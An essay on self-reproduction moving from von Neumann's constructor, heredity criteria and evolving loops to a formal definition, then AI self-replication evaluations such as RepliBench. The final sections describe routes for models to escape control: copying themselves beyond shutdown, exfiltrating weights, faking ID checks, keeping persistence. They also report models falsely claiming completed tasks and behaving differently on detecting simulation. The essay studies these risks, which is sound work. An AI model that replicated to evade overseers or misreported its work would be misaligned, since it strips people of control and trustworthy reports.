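Rocha takes this reading too far in writing that von Neumann was not looking to show how machines can reproduce themselves. Von Neumann's later manuscript lists that among its five main questions, and he answered it at length. Evolution comes last on the list, and he made only a few remarks about it. He admitted that he lacked a clear definition of what would make one machine more "efficient" than another. His comment about mutation was a suggestion for dealing with crystals, and he never turned it into a formal definition.

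Sayama and Nehaniv have since made heritable variation a criterion. They hold that a self-reproducer must be able to replicate itself and be capable of inheritable mutation.

### Why a separate description helps

Von Neumann's machine D consists of a constructor, a copier and a control. Suppose its tape describes both D and another machine F, such as a timer that sends out a pulse every ten steps. D then builds another D and a timer, and supplies a copy of the whole tape. A parent without a timer can therefore have offspring that do more than it does, provided that the timer's description has first been added to the tape. Von Neumann compared this arrangement to a gene, which reproduces itself and also prompts the production of particular enzymes.

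Suppose both parent and offspring have timers, and one element of the parent changes at random. The effect depends on which element changes.

| Place of the change | Effect on the offspring |
|---|---|
| The parent's constructor, copier or control | Usually no complete offspring |
| The parent's timer | None, since the tape still describes the old timer |
| The part of the tape that describes D | An altered and probably sterile machine |
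| The part of the tape that describes the timer | A working machine with an altered timer, which its own offspring inherit |

Suppose the last kind of change turns the ten-step timer into a twelve-step one. The constructor follows the altered tape and builds a twelve-step timer. The copier duplicates the altered tape without interpreting it, so the tapes of the offspring and all its descendants also specify twelve steps. If instead the parent's timer wears out and starts to run at twelve steps, its tape still specifies ten, so its offspring get a ten-step timer.

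A machine that reproduces by inspecting itself would copy the worn timer, along with any other damage. Unlike Langton's, such a machine can meet this criterion, because its changes can be inherited. But Taylor points out in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that a separate description has a further benefit. One section of the tape, the description of F, can change without affecting the machinery of reproduction. A self-inspecting machine might have no part like that.

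Taylor calls this a guarantee, which is a little too strong, because it holds only if the changed F doesn't interfere with the rest of the machine. A mutated timer that sent pulses into the copier could be as lethal as damage to the copier itself.

The form of the description matters too. Von Neumann thought it better for the tape to list the steps of construction than to list the parts and how they fit together. Taylor gives an evolutionary reason: changing an early step can alter the whole layout, while changing a late step adjusts a detail, so mutations have effects of widely varying size. The code for reading the tape, however, should hardly vary, because a new meaning for one instruction would affect everything the tape describes. Rocha suggests that this is very likely why the genetic code is almost the same in all living things.

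### Limited and unlimited heredity

Replicators vary widely in their capacity for heritable mutation. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argue that life depends on replicators with unlimited heredity, meaning they can exist in an indefinitely large number of forms. Replicators with limited heredity can exist in only a few.

Some things multiply without heredity. *A New Replicator* (Zachar and Szathmáry, 2010) gives the example of glycolaldehyde, a small molecule that enters a cycle of reactions and comes out as two. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had proposed a test to distinguish such cases from true replication. If a process turns one A into two As, it should also turn a variant B into two Bs. Glycolaldehyde fails because the cycle does not reproduce a change made to the molecule. Zachar and Szathmáry still prefer to call it a "non-informational" replicator,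 though they accept that this choice is partly arbitrary.

Suppose a replicator has only five possible types. A population of a thousand can easily include all five, and once selection has favoured the best of them, nothing new can appear. Freitas and Merkle likewise say that limited heredity in general allows too few types for much evolution.

A string of n symbols from an alphabet of k has k^n possible types. DNA has four symbols, so a strand of ten has 4^10 possible types, or about a million. A strand of 100 has about 1.6 × 10^60, more than any population could contain.

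Zachar and Szathmáry put the boundary between limited and unlimited heredity where the number of possible types equals the number of individuals. In a population of a billion, a DNA strand of 14 symbols has limited heredity because it has only 268 million possible types. A strand of 15 symbols has 1.07 billion, so its heredity is unlimited. If the population doubled, the longer strand's heredity would become limited too. The exact boundary depends on population size, but there is a real difference between a population that can try every type and one that never will.

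For a whole machine, k^n overcounts the possible types, because many strings would not describe anything that can reproduce. Taylor therefore counts only the forms that can reproduce their own kind and that mutations can reach from one another. If r of a tape's n binary digits describe the reproductive machinery, which must stay unchanged, at most n − r digits can vary. A hundred free digits still allow 2^100 (about 10^30) types, though most of them would describe nothing useful.

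### Taylor's argument for putting heredity first

Taylor distinguishes three questions about any replicator. How much of the copying process does the replicator encode, and how much do the laws of its world supply? Does it need help from other physical machinery? How many different forms can it take and still reproduce?

Most work on artificial replicators has used the first question to separate trivial from non-trivial copying, as Langton did when he required the loop to direct its own copying. Taylor considers this a mistake for anyone interested in evolution, which depends on the number of forms, because a structure could encode every step of its copying and still have no variants for selection to work on. Sayama and Nehaniv agree that Langton's criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining how complexity grows.

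Taylor also argues that including copying instructions in a replicator's description can hinder evolution, because mutations can damage those instructions. In Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, each program encodes its own copier, and the operating system executes the code. The programs are easy to disrupt, and Taylor thinks this is why they can interact directly only by reading one another's instructions. Taylor would rather start a long evolutionary process with a molecule that its surroundings copy. More elaborate copying machinery could evolve later, as seems to have happened in biology.

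This is nearly the opposite of Langton's requirement. A strand that carries information but does nothing to copy itself would fail Langton's test, but Taylor considers it the best place to start.

But the parity rule copies strands of this kind, including any changes to them, and a strip of 1,000 cells has 2^1000 possible patterns. If the criterion requires only copying and heritable change, the parity rule meets it with unlimited heredity. Sayama and Nehaniv still class the rule as trivial. They can do so because their criterion also requires the ability to replicate "itself", but then that word has to exclude the parity rule, since the requirement of heritable variation does not.

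Taylor's partial answer is that selection has no basis if the surroundings copy every form equally well, so the forms must also differ in some way that affects their success, such as stability or the ability to speed up a chemical reaction. Patterns under the parity rule don't differ in this way. The rule only adds states, so when two spreading patterns meet, the result is the sum of what each would have produced alone, and neither can displace the other.

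The stricter version still admits things that do none of their own copying. People who receive a chain letter copy it, sometimes change the wording, and send on some versions more often than others. The letter therefore has heritable variation and undergoes selection. Zachar and Szathmáry would accept this, because they want their definition to cover ideas and songs that spread by imitation. They hold that anything, not only the parent, may carry the information from parent to offspring. By the same reasoning, a file of weights has unlimited heredity no matter who copies it.

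The heredity criterion and Langton's criterion can classify the same replicator differently because they test for different properties. Taylor's argument about which replicators can evolve is convincing, but it is no reason to think that a replicator with many possible forms contributes more to its own copying than one with few.

### Loops that evolve

In the late 1990s, decades after von Neumann's lectures, Hiroki Sayama produced the first cellular automaton in which self-reproducing structures evolved by natural selection. He made it by modifying Langton's loop and named it the evoloop.

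Langton's colonies could not have evolved for long, because dead loops filled the space behind the growing edge. Sayama added a ninth cell state, called the dissolving state, to Langton's eight. It appears when cells get into a situation that the ordinary rules don't cover, then spreads through the connected live cells and erases them. Loops can therefore die and leave room for others. Sayama also rewrote the rules so that loops could keep working in a much wider range of situations, and an accident no longer always destroyed the loop. According to Sayama (1998), mortality, interaction between individuals and robustness to variation made evolution possible.

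The variation comes from collisions between loops during copying, which can change the program that a daughter receives. Many altered daughters fail, but some can still reproduce and pass the altered program on. The rules contain no measure of fitness and do not treat a loop as a unit, since each cell responds only to its neighbours. Sayama (1999), in *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata*, emphasises that no mechanism was included explicitly to promote evolution. The grid also uses no random numbers, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history.

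The loops evolved to be smaller. Small loops have less to build and reproduce faster, so they spread at the expense of larger ones. Oros and Nehaniv, who gave the loops a form of sex in *Sexyloop* (2007), report that in the original evoloop, after a certain time, every loop that could still reproduce belonged to the smallest and fastest species.

This result encouraged the view that replicators in cellular automata have little room to evolve. Salzberg, Antony and Sayama replied by identifying the genetic program of individual loops and tracing their ancestry. They found complex diversification that a count of loop sizes would miss, because loops of the same size can have different programs. Sayama and Nehaniv report that loops continued to evolve long after they reached the smallest size.

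The reply shows that the loops did more than shrink, but it doesn't remove the worry. Salzberg and colleagues found that the number of possible programs rises combinatorially with loop size. Selection for small loops therefore moves the population towards the sizes with the fewest possible programs.

### Capacity and actual variation

Von Neumann worked out what a mutation would do, but his machine has no source of variation. Its grid follows fixed rules and its copier makes no mistakes, so each offspring is the same as its parent as long as the space around the machine is empty and nothing interferes.

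In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv tested his analysis by editing the tapes of such machines. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, some edits produced offspring that could not survive or copying that never finished. Others were inherited without affecting reproduction, and some made a lineage more complex. The machine can therefore pass on variation, but the researchers had to introduce it, whereas in the evoloop it arises from collisions between loops.

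A criterion for classifying replicators should require the capacity for heritable variation rather than actual variation. If it required actual variation, the same machine would count as a self-reproducer on a grid with occasional errors but not on one without them, which seems wrong because the machine is no different. Zachar and Szathmáry mention an ideal gene whose proofreading never fails, and treat it as an exact replicator with no short-term evolution. But if someone replaced the gene with a variant, the same machinery would copy the variant perfectly. By Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's substitution test, the gene therefore has heredity and lacks only a supply of variants.

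However, capacity alone is a poor guide to what a population will do. Sayama and Nehaniv list five conditions for Darwinian evolution: offspring inherit traits, they can differ from their parents, the differences affect reproductive success, individuals have finite lifetimes, and space and resources are finite. Von Neumann saw that his machines would conflict if they grew into one another, and thought this might provide natural selection. But he also expected collisions to cause unforeseeable malfunctions, and his machine tolerates accidents far less well than the evoloop does. Sayama and Nehaniv consider it an open problem to make von Neumann's machine robust to collisions and noise.

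### Variation without growth in complexity

A replicator can meet this criterion, and even evolve, without becoming more complicated. That is a serious objection if von Neumann's real question was how machines could become more complicated.

An early example came from Nils Barricelli, who ran evolution experiments on von Neumann's computer at Princeton in 1953. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in an online history of self-replicating machines, describes a simpler system that he had first worked through by hand. It was a row of squares, some holding a small positive or negative whole number. At each step, every number stayed in place and copied itself into another square. Its value set how many squares away the copy went, and its sign set the direction. A 3, for example, put another 3 three squares away. When two different numbers copied themselves into the same square, a new number appeared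 there and copied itself in the same way.

Barricelli's numbers had heritable mutations, and the population could adapt to its conditions and stabilize. But Barricelli saw that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". Their heredity was limited because the only types available were the numbers themselves.

Barricelli then changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number in a particular position nearby. Groups of numbers that depended on one another began to appear and reproduce. They mutated, exchanged material, suffered from parasites and repaired damage. In contests between groups, he found that evolution had improved their ability to survive. He credited this to cooperation. The change also replaced single symbols with strings of symbols, which greatly increased the number of possible types.

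Even so, a large number of types is not enough to keep complexity growing. Sayama and Nehaniv note that in nearly all the evolving systems they review, one or a few successful species eventually took over, and that nobody yet knows a general way to prevent this. They accept that von Neumann's criterion does not guarantee evolution, let alone an increase in complexity, but they defend it as a necessary condition because complexity cannot evolve in a population of self-reproducers unless changes are heritable.

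That defence is sound, but selection favours whatever multiplies best, and complexity spreads only where it helps. A loop with extra machinery would have more to build before it could reproduce, so smaller loops would fill the available space first unless the machinery made up for the delay.

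## Telling self-reproduction from copying by intervention

Langton required a structure to direct its own copying, but he gave no procedure for checking that it does. Heritable variation doesn't show this either, because the parity rule does all the copying itself and still passes on every change to a pattern. One way to check is to blank out part of an object and see whether copies still appear. If they do, that part was not making them.

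In November 2026 Doubrovinski turned this idea into a definition of self-reproduction for cellular automata. Doubrovinski posed the question and directed the work, and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed and wrote the definition and the proofs about it. Roughly, the object must multiply and consist of a description and a machine, the description must determine the machine, and the copying must stop when the machine is gone.

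The exact version needs a measure of how much information one pattern contains about another. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, so a row of a million 1s has low complexity and a million random binary digits have a complexity of about a million. The conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y, so it is close to zero if y contains a copy of x.

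Statistical tests of causation usually need many observations. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, showed how to use Kolmogorov complexity instead, so that one can ask whether a single object caused another. Under Doubrovinski's criterion, which builds on this, a daughter can count as a copy even at a different stage of its cycle from its parent, if a short program can recover the parent from it.

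### The four conditions

The object must proliferate. It starts as a patch of cells with blank cells around it and, as in Moore's criterion, the number of separate descendants must grow without limit. The account of what a descendant is, however, is stricter than Moore's. The parent must determine the offspring, the surroundings must not account for it, and it must be possible to recover the parent from the offspring. In symbols, let x be the contents of the parent's patch, v the contents of a later patch of the same shape, and y everything else at the start that could have affected v. Let θ stand for the rule, the time elapsed and the positions of the patches. Then, for some small allowance of k bits:

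- K(v | θ, x) ≤ k
- K(v | θ, y) ≥ K(v | θ) − k
- K(x | θ, v) ≤ k

The middle line excludes a grid that someone has stocked with ready-made copies, because the stock would then make the "offspring" easy to describe.

The object must also split into two parts, a description and a machine. Changes to the description, which Doubrovinski calls the code, reappear in the offspring, while changes to the machine do not. To test a part, one overwrites it with other contents δ, leaves the rest of the parent ρ unchanged, runs the grid again and examines v′, the contents of the place where the offspring should be. For at least half of all possible δ in the description, K(δ | θ, ρ, v′) ≤ k must hold, so the change can be recovered from the offspring. For at least half of all possible δ in the machine, v′ must carry at most k bits of information about δ. The response to changes identifies which cells are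 the tape, so nobody has to decide this in advance. Biologists draw a similar line between the germ line, whose mutations pass to offspring, and the rest of the body.

The machine must be decodable from the description. If m is the machine, γ the description, φ the rule and A the patch, then K(m | φ, A, γ) ≤ c for some modest number c. Listing the states of 10,000 cells in von Neumann's grid can take about 48,600 bits. But if the tape describes those cells, a program that decodes the tape's notation can write them all out, and the program need not be longer for a bigger machine.

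Finally, the description must not multiply without the machine. The test is to blank all the machine's cells, leave the description in place, and run the grid. The number of copies of the description must always stay below some fixed number N₀. In symbols, if x′ is what remains in the patch, the grid must never hold N₀ separate patches v′ with K(x′ | θ, v′) ≤ k.

Like Langton's criterion, these conditions exclude anything that multiplies without a separate description. A reason to treat such things differently comes from Marletto (2014), who argues in *Constructor Theory of Life* that when the laws of physics do not already contain an object's design, the object can reproduce accurately only by copying a description and rebuilding the rest from it. Laws would contain a bacterium's design if they included a special interaction that copied its arrangement of atoms onto raw materials, much as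 the parity rule contains the ability to copy any pattern. Crystals and short RNA strands replicate without this two-step process, but only crudely. So the definition suits complicated things that reproduce accurately, but it leaves out the simplest replicators.

### How the trivial rules fail

Under the infection rule, live regions grow and merge but never split. Every connected region contains at least one region from the step before, so the number of regions cannot rise. Since each descendant needs its own region, a pattern that starts as three clusters can never have more than three descendants at once, so it fails the proliferation condition.

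Moore's criterion excluded the infection rule in much the same way, but it admitted lone live cells under other simple rules. Doubrovinski's definition excludes those too, because the object must contain both a description and a machine, and one cell can't be split into the two. Herman's single-cell computer fails the definition for the same reason.

Patterns under the parity rule proliferate, so another condition has to exclude them. In a single row whose only live cells are at positions 0 and 1, we can call cell 0 the description and cell 1 the machine. If we blank cell 1, the remaining cell becomes two cells at step 2, at −2 and 2, and four at step 6, at −6, −2, 2 and 6. The intact pair also has two copies at step 2 and four at step 6, so removing the machine makes no difference to the copying. The same happens however we divide a pattern, because the rule copies every pattern, including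 whatever remains after a part is removed.

### Choosing what to remove

This test works because it removes the machine and leaves the description. Adams and Lipson's comparison in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* removes the whole object, which is much less informative. Under the parity rule, removing a pattern from an otherwise blank grid prevents any copies of it from appearing. By that comparison, copying depends entirely on the pattern's presence, although the rule does all the copying.

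One can also delete single cells without first working out what they do. Yin (2026) did this in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, after searching all 262,144 two-state rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. Under 20,152 of them, some pattern multiplied. Yin ran 1,000 of these rules for longer and confirmed multiplication in 978, then tried to put a multiplying pattern from each on an empty grid and delete one cell at a time.

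| Result | Rules |
|---|---|
| At least half of the deletions stopped the replication | 203 |
| The pattern tolerated the deletions | 571 |
| Patterns multiplied only from a random starting grid, not alone | 119 |
| Yin could not carry out the test | 85 |

Yin calls the 203 "causal" self-replicators and uses them to estimate that 1.56% of all the rules support one. The 119 are a reminder that a replicator need not be a single compact thing. In *Rethinking Self-Replication*, Hintze and Bohm (2025) report replicators made of several separate parts in an automaton called Outlier.

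I don't think deleting single cells shows which patterns do their own copying. A pattern that only triggers the rule could be just as sensitive to damage as one that copies itself. Yin suggests that some of the 571 are robust self-replicators, which keep replicating despite damage. But some may instead be patterns under a rule that copies everything, since such a rule would copy a pattern with a missing cell just as it would any other pattern.

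### Why watching is not enough

Doubrovinski proves that studying an object without intervening cannot distinguish self-reproduction from copying, even with a complete record of the object's history. The proof uses two imaginary worlds in which an object consists of a tape and a machine, both written as binary digits. In both worlds, every object has two identical offspring, and each offspring gets a copy of the tape. The offspring's machine is built by reading the first three digits of the tape in one world and by copying the parent's machine in the other.

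| Parent | Offspring where machines are built | Offspring where machines are copied |
|---|---|---|
| Tape 10110, machine 101 | Tape 10110, machine 101 | Tape 10110, machine 101 |
| Tape 10110, machine 111 | Tape 10110, machine 101 | Tape 10110, machine 111 |
| Tape 11110, machine 101 | Tape 11110, machine 111 | Tape 11110, machine 101 |

Starting from the parent in the first row, both worlds produce the same family tree forever, so any quantity calculated from that tree is the same for both. The difference appears only if someone changes the machine or the tape, as in the other two rows. Cotler and colleagues' condition, which counts copies of a changing pattern, can't be used to distinguish the two worlds either, though they meant it only as a minimum requirement.

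The record alone is not enough to tell self-reproduction from copying. In a cellular automaton, one can simulate the change because the rule is known.

Neither machine in the example helps produce its offspring, because the offspring appear whatever the machine contains. So whether a machine is built or copied is a separate question from whether it does the building. The removal condition addresses whether the machine does the building, and the heritability condition is meant to address whether it is built or copied.

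But a machine that reproduces by copying can still pass the heritability condition. The test involves overwriting the whole machine with arbitrary contents, which would break almost any complicated machine. The broken machine would produce no offspring, so no trace of the change would appear where the offspring should be, and the machine would pass. A machine that carries an accurate description of itself but never follows it, and instead copies both itself and its tape by inspection, could therefore satisfy all four conditions.

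Small changes that leave the machine working are more revealing. For example, offspring inherit the wear in a parent's timer only if the parent copies itself by inspection. The definition would be better if it used such changes.

### How much the machine contributes

An object can satisfy all four conditions even though the rule does nearly all of the copying, as in Doubrovinski's example of a catalyst. Suppose the rule copies a string of description cells only when a special machine cell is next to it, and puts a new machine cell next to each finished copy. An object made of one machine cell and a string of 1,000 random digits then multiplies, and its copies inherit changes to the string. The machine is easy to decode because it is a single cell, and the copying stops without it.

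So Doubrovinski also measures the machine's contribution, by looking for the simplest thing that could take its place. A stand-in m′ occupies the machine's cells in the original parent. It works if the grid eventually holds any number of copies of the original object, complete with the original machine. The contribution ν is the lowest complexity of any stand-in that works, given the rule:

ν = min K(m′ | φ, A, M)

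Here M is the set of cells the machine occupies. For the catalyst, ν is only a few bits, however long the string is. A large and intricate machine has an equally small ν if one cell beside the description would have had the same effect. Parts that play no role in the copying do not increase ν, because a stand-in can omit them.

A second example shows why the measure has to take the rule into account. Suppose the rule copies an object only if its machine matches a key, a particular string of 100 random binary digits. Only one possible machine in 2^100, or about 10^30, would work, so judged by the rarity of working machines, this one contributes 100 bits. But the rule already contains the key, so a very short program can output it when given the rule, and ν is small.

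A rule could also require a different key for each description, calculated from that description. Even the simplest working stand-in might then be complicated. The heritability condition excludes this case, because a randomly changed description would no longer match its key and so would produce no offspring to inherit the change.

### Search and proof

ν can be misleadingly low, because the shortest program for a machine may be one that searches for such a machine. The program could go through all possible machines in order, test each with a suitable tape, and output the first that reproduces. It would be short no matter how complicated the machine it found. If it worked, even von Neumann's machine would have a low ν, hardly higher than a catalyst's.

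Such a search might not work. A candidate might make a million copies and then fail, so no finite test can confirm that it will go on forever. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin also implies that nobody can prove that a particular object's complexity exceeds some fixed limit, so nobody could prove that a particular machine has a large ν.

Doubrovinski instead proposes fixing a set of axioms, such as the Peano axioms for whole numbers, and measuring the length of the shortest proof that some stand-in works. A search can confirm that a machine has made 1,000 copies by a certain step, but the proof has to show that it will make N copies for every N, which successful trials can't establish. For the catalyst, a brief argument is enough because the rule copies the string next to a machine cell and gives the copy its own machine cell, so each generation leads to the next. For von Neumann's machine, one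 would presumably have to prove that the constructor builds what the tape describes and that the copier duplicates the tape. Doubrovinski expects that proof to be much longer, but has not worked out either length for an actual rule.

Proof length has the advantage that anyone could, in principle, find out whether a proof shorter than a given length exists by checking every shorter string. It depends on the axioms, since stronger ones can shorten some proofs enormously.

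Measuring by proof length could also credit an object with the rule's complexity, which is the mistake that the example of the key was meant to expose. Suppose a single live cell sets off an elaborate construction that the rule carries out. The cell contributes almost nothing, and ν would be a few bits, but proving that the construction works could take many pages because the rule is complicated. It is safer to regard ν as the right idea, with a flaw that matters if searching takes no effort. In practice searching takes effort, and one can ask for the simplest stand-in that somebody could write down.

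### Von Neumann's machine and the limits of the definition

A definition of self-reproduction should include von Neumann's machine. Doubrovinski shows that this definition would include it if three hypotheses held: the machine makes exact, separate copies of itself without limit; its offspring inherit changes to the tape but not changes to the machine; and the tape does not multiply alone. Doubrovinski conjectures that some complete version of the machine satisfies all three.

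Von Neumann did not specify every cell of his design, so one first needs a complete machine. Doubrovinski notes that full implementations such as Pesavento's use an extended rule, but the documentation for Golly, a program for running cellular automata, lists a complete self-replicating machine in the original 29-state grid.

The hypothesis about unlimited copies is probably the hardest to prove, because each machine has to place its offspring where they will never collide with one another or with later generations. Simulation can check only finitely many generations, so a proof would have to rely on how the machine's parts work. The hypothesis about the tape looks easy to prove, because tape cells should stay as they are when no pulses reach them.

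The hypothesis about inheritance is false as worded. The definition allows a change to put any of the 29 states in any tape cell, so a random filling of 1,000 cells carries about 4,860 bits. But the machine's tapes use only two symbols, so a copy of that length can carry at most 1,000 bits, and no one could recover the whole change from the offspring. Even a random tape of 0s and 1s would disrupt Pesavento's machine, which uses the group 11011 to mark the boundary between phases. A random five-symbol group has a 1 in 32 chance of being a false marker, so a tape of 100 such groups has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Limiting the test to small changes that keep the tape readable should fix this, just as small changes to the machine give a better test of whether it is built or copied.

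The definition also depends on conditions that rarely hold outside a cellular automaton. In an automaton, an experimenter knows the whole rule, can restart from exactly the same state, and can blank any cell without changing its neighbours. A biologist can't remove the enzymes from a living cell and leave everything else in place, and nobody can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of a bacterium given the laws of chemistry. But one can apply the two central ideas without this precision.

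### The removal test and the stand-in test

The removal test is to take away the part that supposedly does the copying, leave the description in place, and see whether copies of the description keep appearing. If they do, something else is making them. For software, this can mean leaving a file on the disk but never running it. A computer virus passes the test because it stops spreading if it is never run. A nightly backup keeps copying a file whether or not anyone runs it, so a file that multiplies only through backups fails.

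Passing shows only that the working part is needed, which can also be true of a catalyst or a key. The stand-in test shows how much the part contributes by replacing it with the simplest thing that keeps the copying going. The copies must still be of the original, including its original working part. If a trivial replacement works, the original part contributed little, however complicated it is. For a virus on an unprotected computer, the replacement might be a single command telling the operating system to copy the virus's file. On a computer that restricts file access, that command would fail, and the simplest working replacement would need some way past the restrictions.

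The result of the stand-in test therefore depends on the surroundings, and it means little without a statement of what the surroundings supply. Adams and Lipson similarly compare a living cell, which needs raw materials and energy, with a biological virus, which also needs a cell.

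## What AI evaluators mean by self-replication

Researchers who test AI systems for self-replication usually care more about the result of the copying than about how much of it the system does. They want to know how many copies could be running, on whose computers, and whether people could stop them, so by their standard even a trivial copy can be dangerous.

Suppose a model in a company's data centre finds a login for a cloud service that nobody is monitoring. It issues one command, and the cloud provider's software starts 1,000 copies of it. By the stand-in test, the model contributed very little, because a one-line script could have replaced it. But when the company switches off the original, the 1,000 copies keep running. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding any particular copy, and each search is independent, they have a 37% chance of finding all the copies when there are 100,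 and about a 1 in 23,000 chance when there are 1,000. Real searches aren't independent, since one login may lead to every copy, but a system still gets harder to stop as its copies spread to different places. Biological viruses also leave nearly all the work of copying to their hosts, and this doesn't make epidemics easier to stop.

AI evaluators worry about copies that nobody controls. The number of copies isn't a problem in itself, as long as the company running them can stop them.

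The system's own contribution still affects how long the copying lasts. In the example, cancelling the login would end the copying, but a model that could then find another way in would be much harder to stop.

### How the definitions differ

Evaluators share a vocabulary, but their definitions differ. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University give one definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory give another in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assesses several dangers of advanced models. Palisade Research gives a third in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue replication". The British government's AI Security Institute has used two definitions, one when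 it announced its *RepliBench* tests in April 2025 and another in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

| Definition | What the system must achieve | Role of people | Must the copy be able to copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A running, separate copy with the same functionality, on a device it has access to | No intervention | Not stated, but expected |
| Liu and colleagues | A complete working replica, with weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines or clusters | No supervision | Not stated |
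| Palisade Research | Copies of itself on computers it has acquired | No oversight | Yes |
| METR | Getting and keeping the resources it needs to run, and evading shutdown | None; the system operates independently of them | Not stated |
| AI Security Institute, April 2025 | Copies that can replicate across the internet | Not stated | Yes |
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | New copies of itself | No explicit request for copies | Not stated |

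In the Fudan definition, "separate" means that the copy must survive when the original stops. Suppose an agent copies its harness to a second computer, but the harness still sends its requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. The original and the copy would both stop if OpenAI turned those servers off, so the copy isn't separate. For this reason, Pan and colleagues mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. They also require the copy to have the same functionality as the original, so that it could replicate further. An agent that installs some other open model on a second computer has done similar work, but without a harness that model can't continue the process.

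Liu and colleagues' definition lists the parts an agent must copy rather than the functions the copy must have. An agent might compress its weights to fit a smaller computer and produce a copy with the same functionality, but it would not have replicated its weights. The two definitions also differ on whether a person may watch. Someone who only watches the whole process has not intervened but has arguably supervised it, so no laboratory experiment could meet the Shanghai wording if it is taken literally.

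METR's definition doesn't mention copying, despite the name. To meet it, a rogue system would need to earn or steal money, turn that money into computing power, and keep control of its computers while people tried to shut it down. Copying itself is an obvious way for such a system to grow and to survive the loss of a machine, but a single agent that paid for its own computing power and stayed hidden would also meet the definition. Making a perfect copy on a computer that its owner could switch off would not be enough.

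The AI Security Institute's later wording adds the condition that the model must make copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so". Palisade Research calls this propensity and separates it from capability, which is whether the system can succeed if it tries. It describes two dangers, that a person deliberately releases a self-copying agent and that an agent copies itself on its own initiative. Keeping propensity and capability separate seems better, because a definition that excludes requested copying leaves out the first danger, even though those copies would be just as hard to stop.

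### What the tests count

The experiments' criteria for success are often weaker than the definitions. Pan and colleagues recorded a success when the model and its agent program were running on the second device and responding to queries. This shows that the copy runs, but not that it can do everything the original can. Palisade Research likewise counted any replica that answered a request as a success, and measured chain replication separately as a stricter standard.

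The gap is widest in the Shanghai experiment. Liu and colleagues put an agent in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers on which software called Kubernetes starts and stops programs on request. The agent was told to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down instances of it. The instructions did not mention copying. Liu and colleagues recorded "replication" if the agent started at least one new instance, even as part of the existing deployment. The agent could do this with just a command to scale up, which Kubernetes would carry out. To complete the task, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the automated process would not shut down.

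Mistral Small 3.1 started new instances in every run but never created a separate deployment, so the shutdown process would remove all its copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, started new instances in only 70% of runs, but it also created a separate deployment in 70%, the highest rate of any model. The Mistral model would therefore seem the greater risk if models were ranked by number of replications, although only Claude's copies could outlast the shutdown process. Claude's copies were still on the same cluster, so its administrators could presumably delete them.

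### RepliBench

Most of these experiments test copying from start to finish, but RepliBench tests the abilities an AI system would need to replicate across the internet. The AI Security Institute adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards to the events needed to produce it. The institute started from successful replication and divided each requirement into smaller ones until it could write a test for each. According to the paper *RepliBench*, this produced 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families across four domains, and the institute tested five leading models on them.

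| Domain | Example task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud account; pass an identity check with a fabricated photo and ID card | Good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure on the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server past security measures | Success against simple security; failure against more realistic defences |
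| Replicating onto compute | Deploy a working copy on another machine that can then do the same | Able to write programs that spread themselves; poor at setting up a robust agent from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Poor at keeping access over time |

The identity check imitated the "Know Your Customer" checks that financial companies use. Models often tried to draw an ID card with a simple graphics program, and the results were crude. The institute expected better image generators to improve the scores substantially.

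The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model needs only a 6.7% chance per attempt to score 50%, since 1 − 0.933^10 is about 0.5.

Success on every component would not prove that a model can complete the whole sequence. Suppose an agent must get through four consecutive stages and has a 6.7% chance of passing each one per attempt. It will succeed about once in 50,000 runs if it gets one try per stage, and about once in 16 if it gets ten. The number of tries it gets depends on whether anyone notices the failures, and the AI Security Institute points out that a real system would have to complete the sequence undetected. An agent can also fail between stages. In Palisade Research's trials,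 the largest loss came when the agent that had broken into a computer handed over to a second agent that was supposed to do the copying.

Failure is more informative than success, because a model that lacks an ability replication requires can't replicate, however good it is at everything else. Developers can use such a failure as part of an argument that a model is safe to release. The AI Security Institute claims only that, under its own account of what replication requires, models that can't perform all the tasks "likely" can't replicate autonomously.

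Some of the components are necessary only on certain routes to self-replication. An agent may have to pass an identity check to rent servers, but not to break into other people's computers. A model doesn't have to steal its own weights if they are already public. A human accomplice could pass the identity check on the model's behalf, and *RepliBench* mentions human assistance as one way to supply the missing abilities. So the failures of 2025 were good evidence about a closed model acting alone and paying for its computers, but much weaker evidence about an open one.

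A model may fail a task that it is able to complete. The institute saw models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, stop after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed unethical. These models might do better if someone removed their tendency to avoid such steps, or if the environment looked real.

### Later results and another way to estimate the risk

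Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models were still best at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and weakest at deploying themselves and keeping access. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to without prompting.

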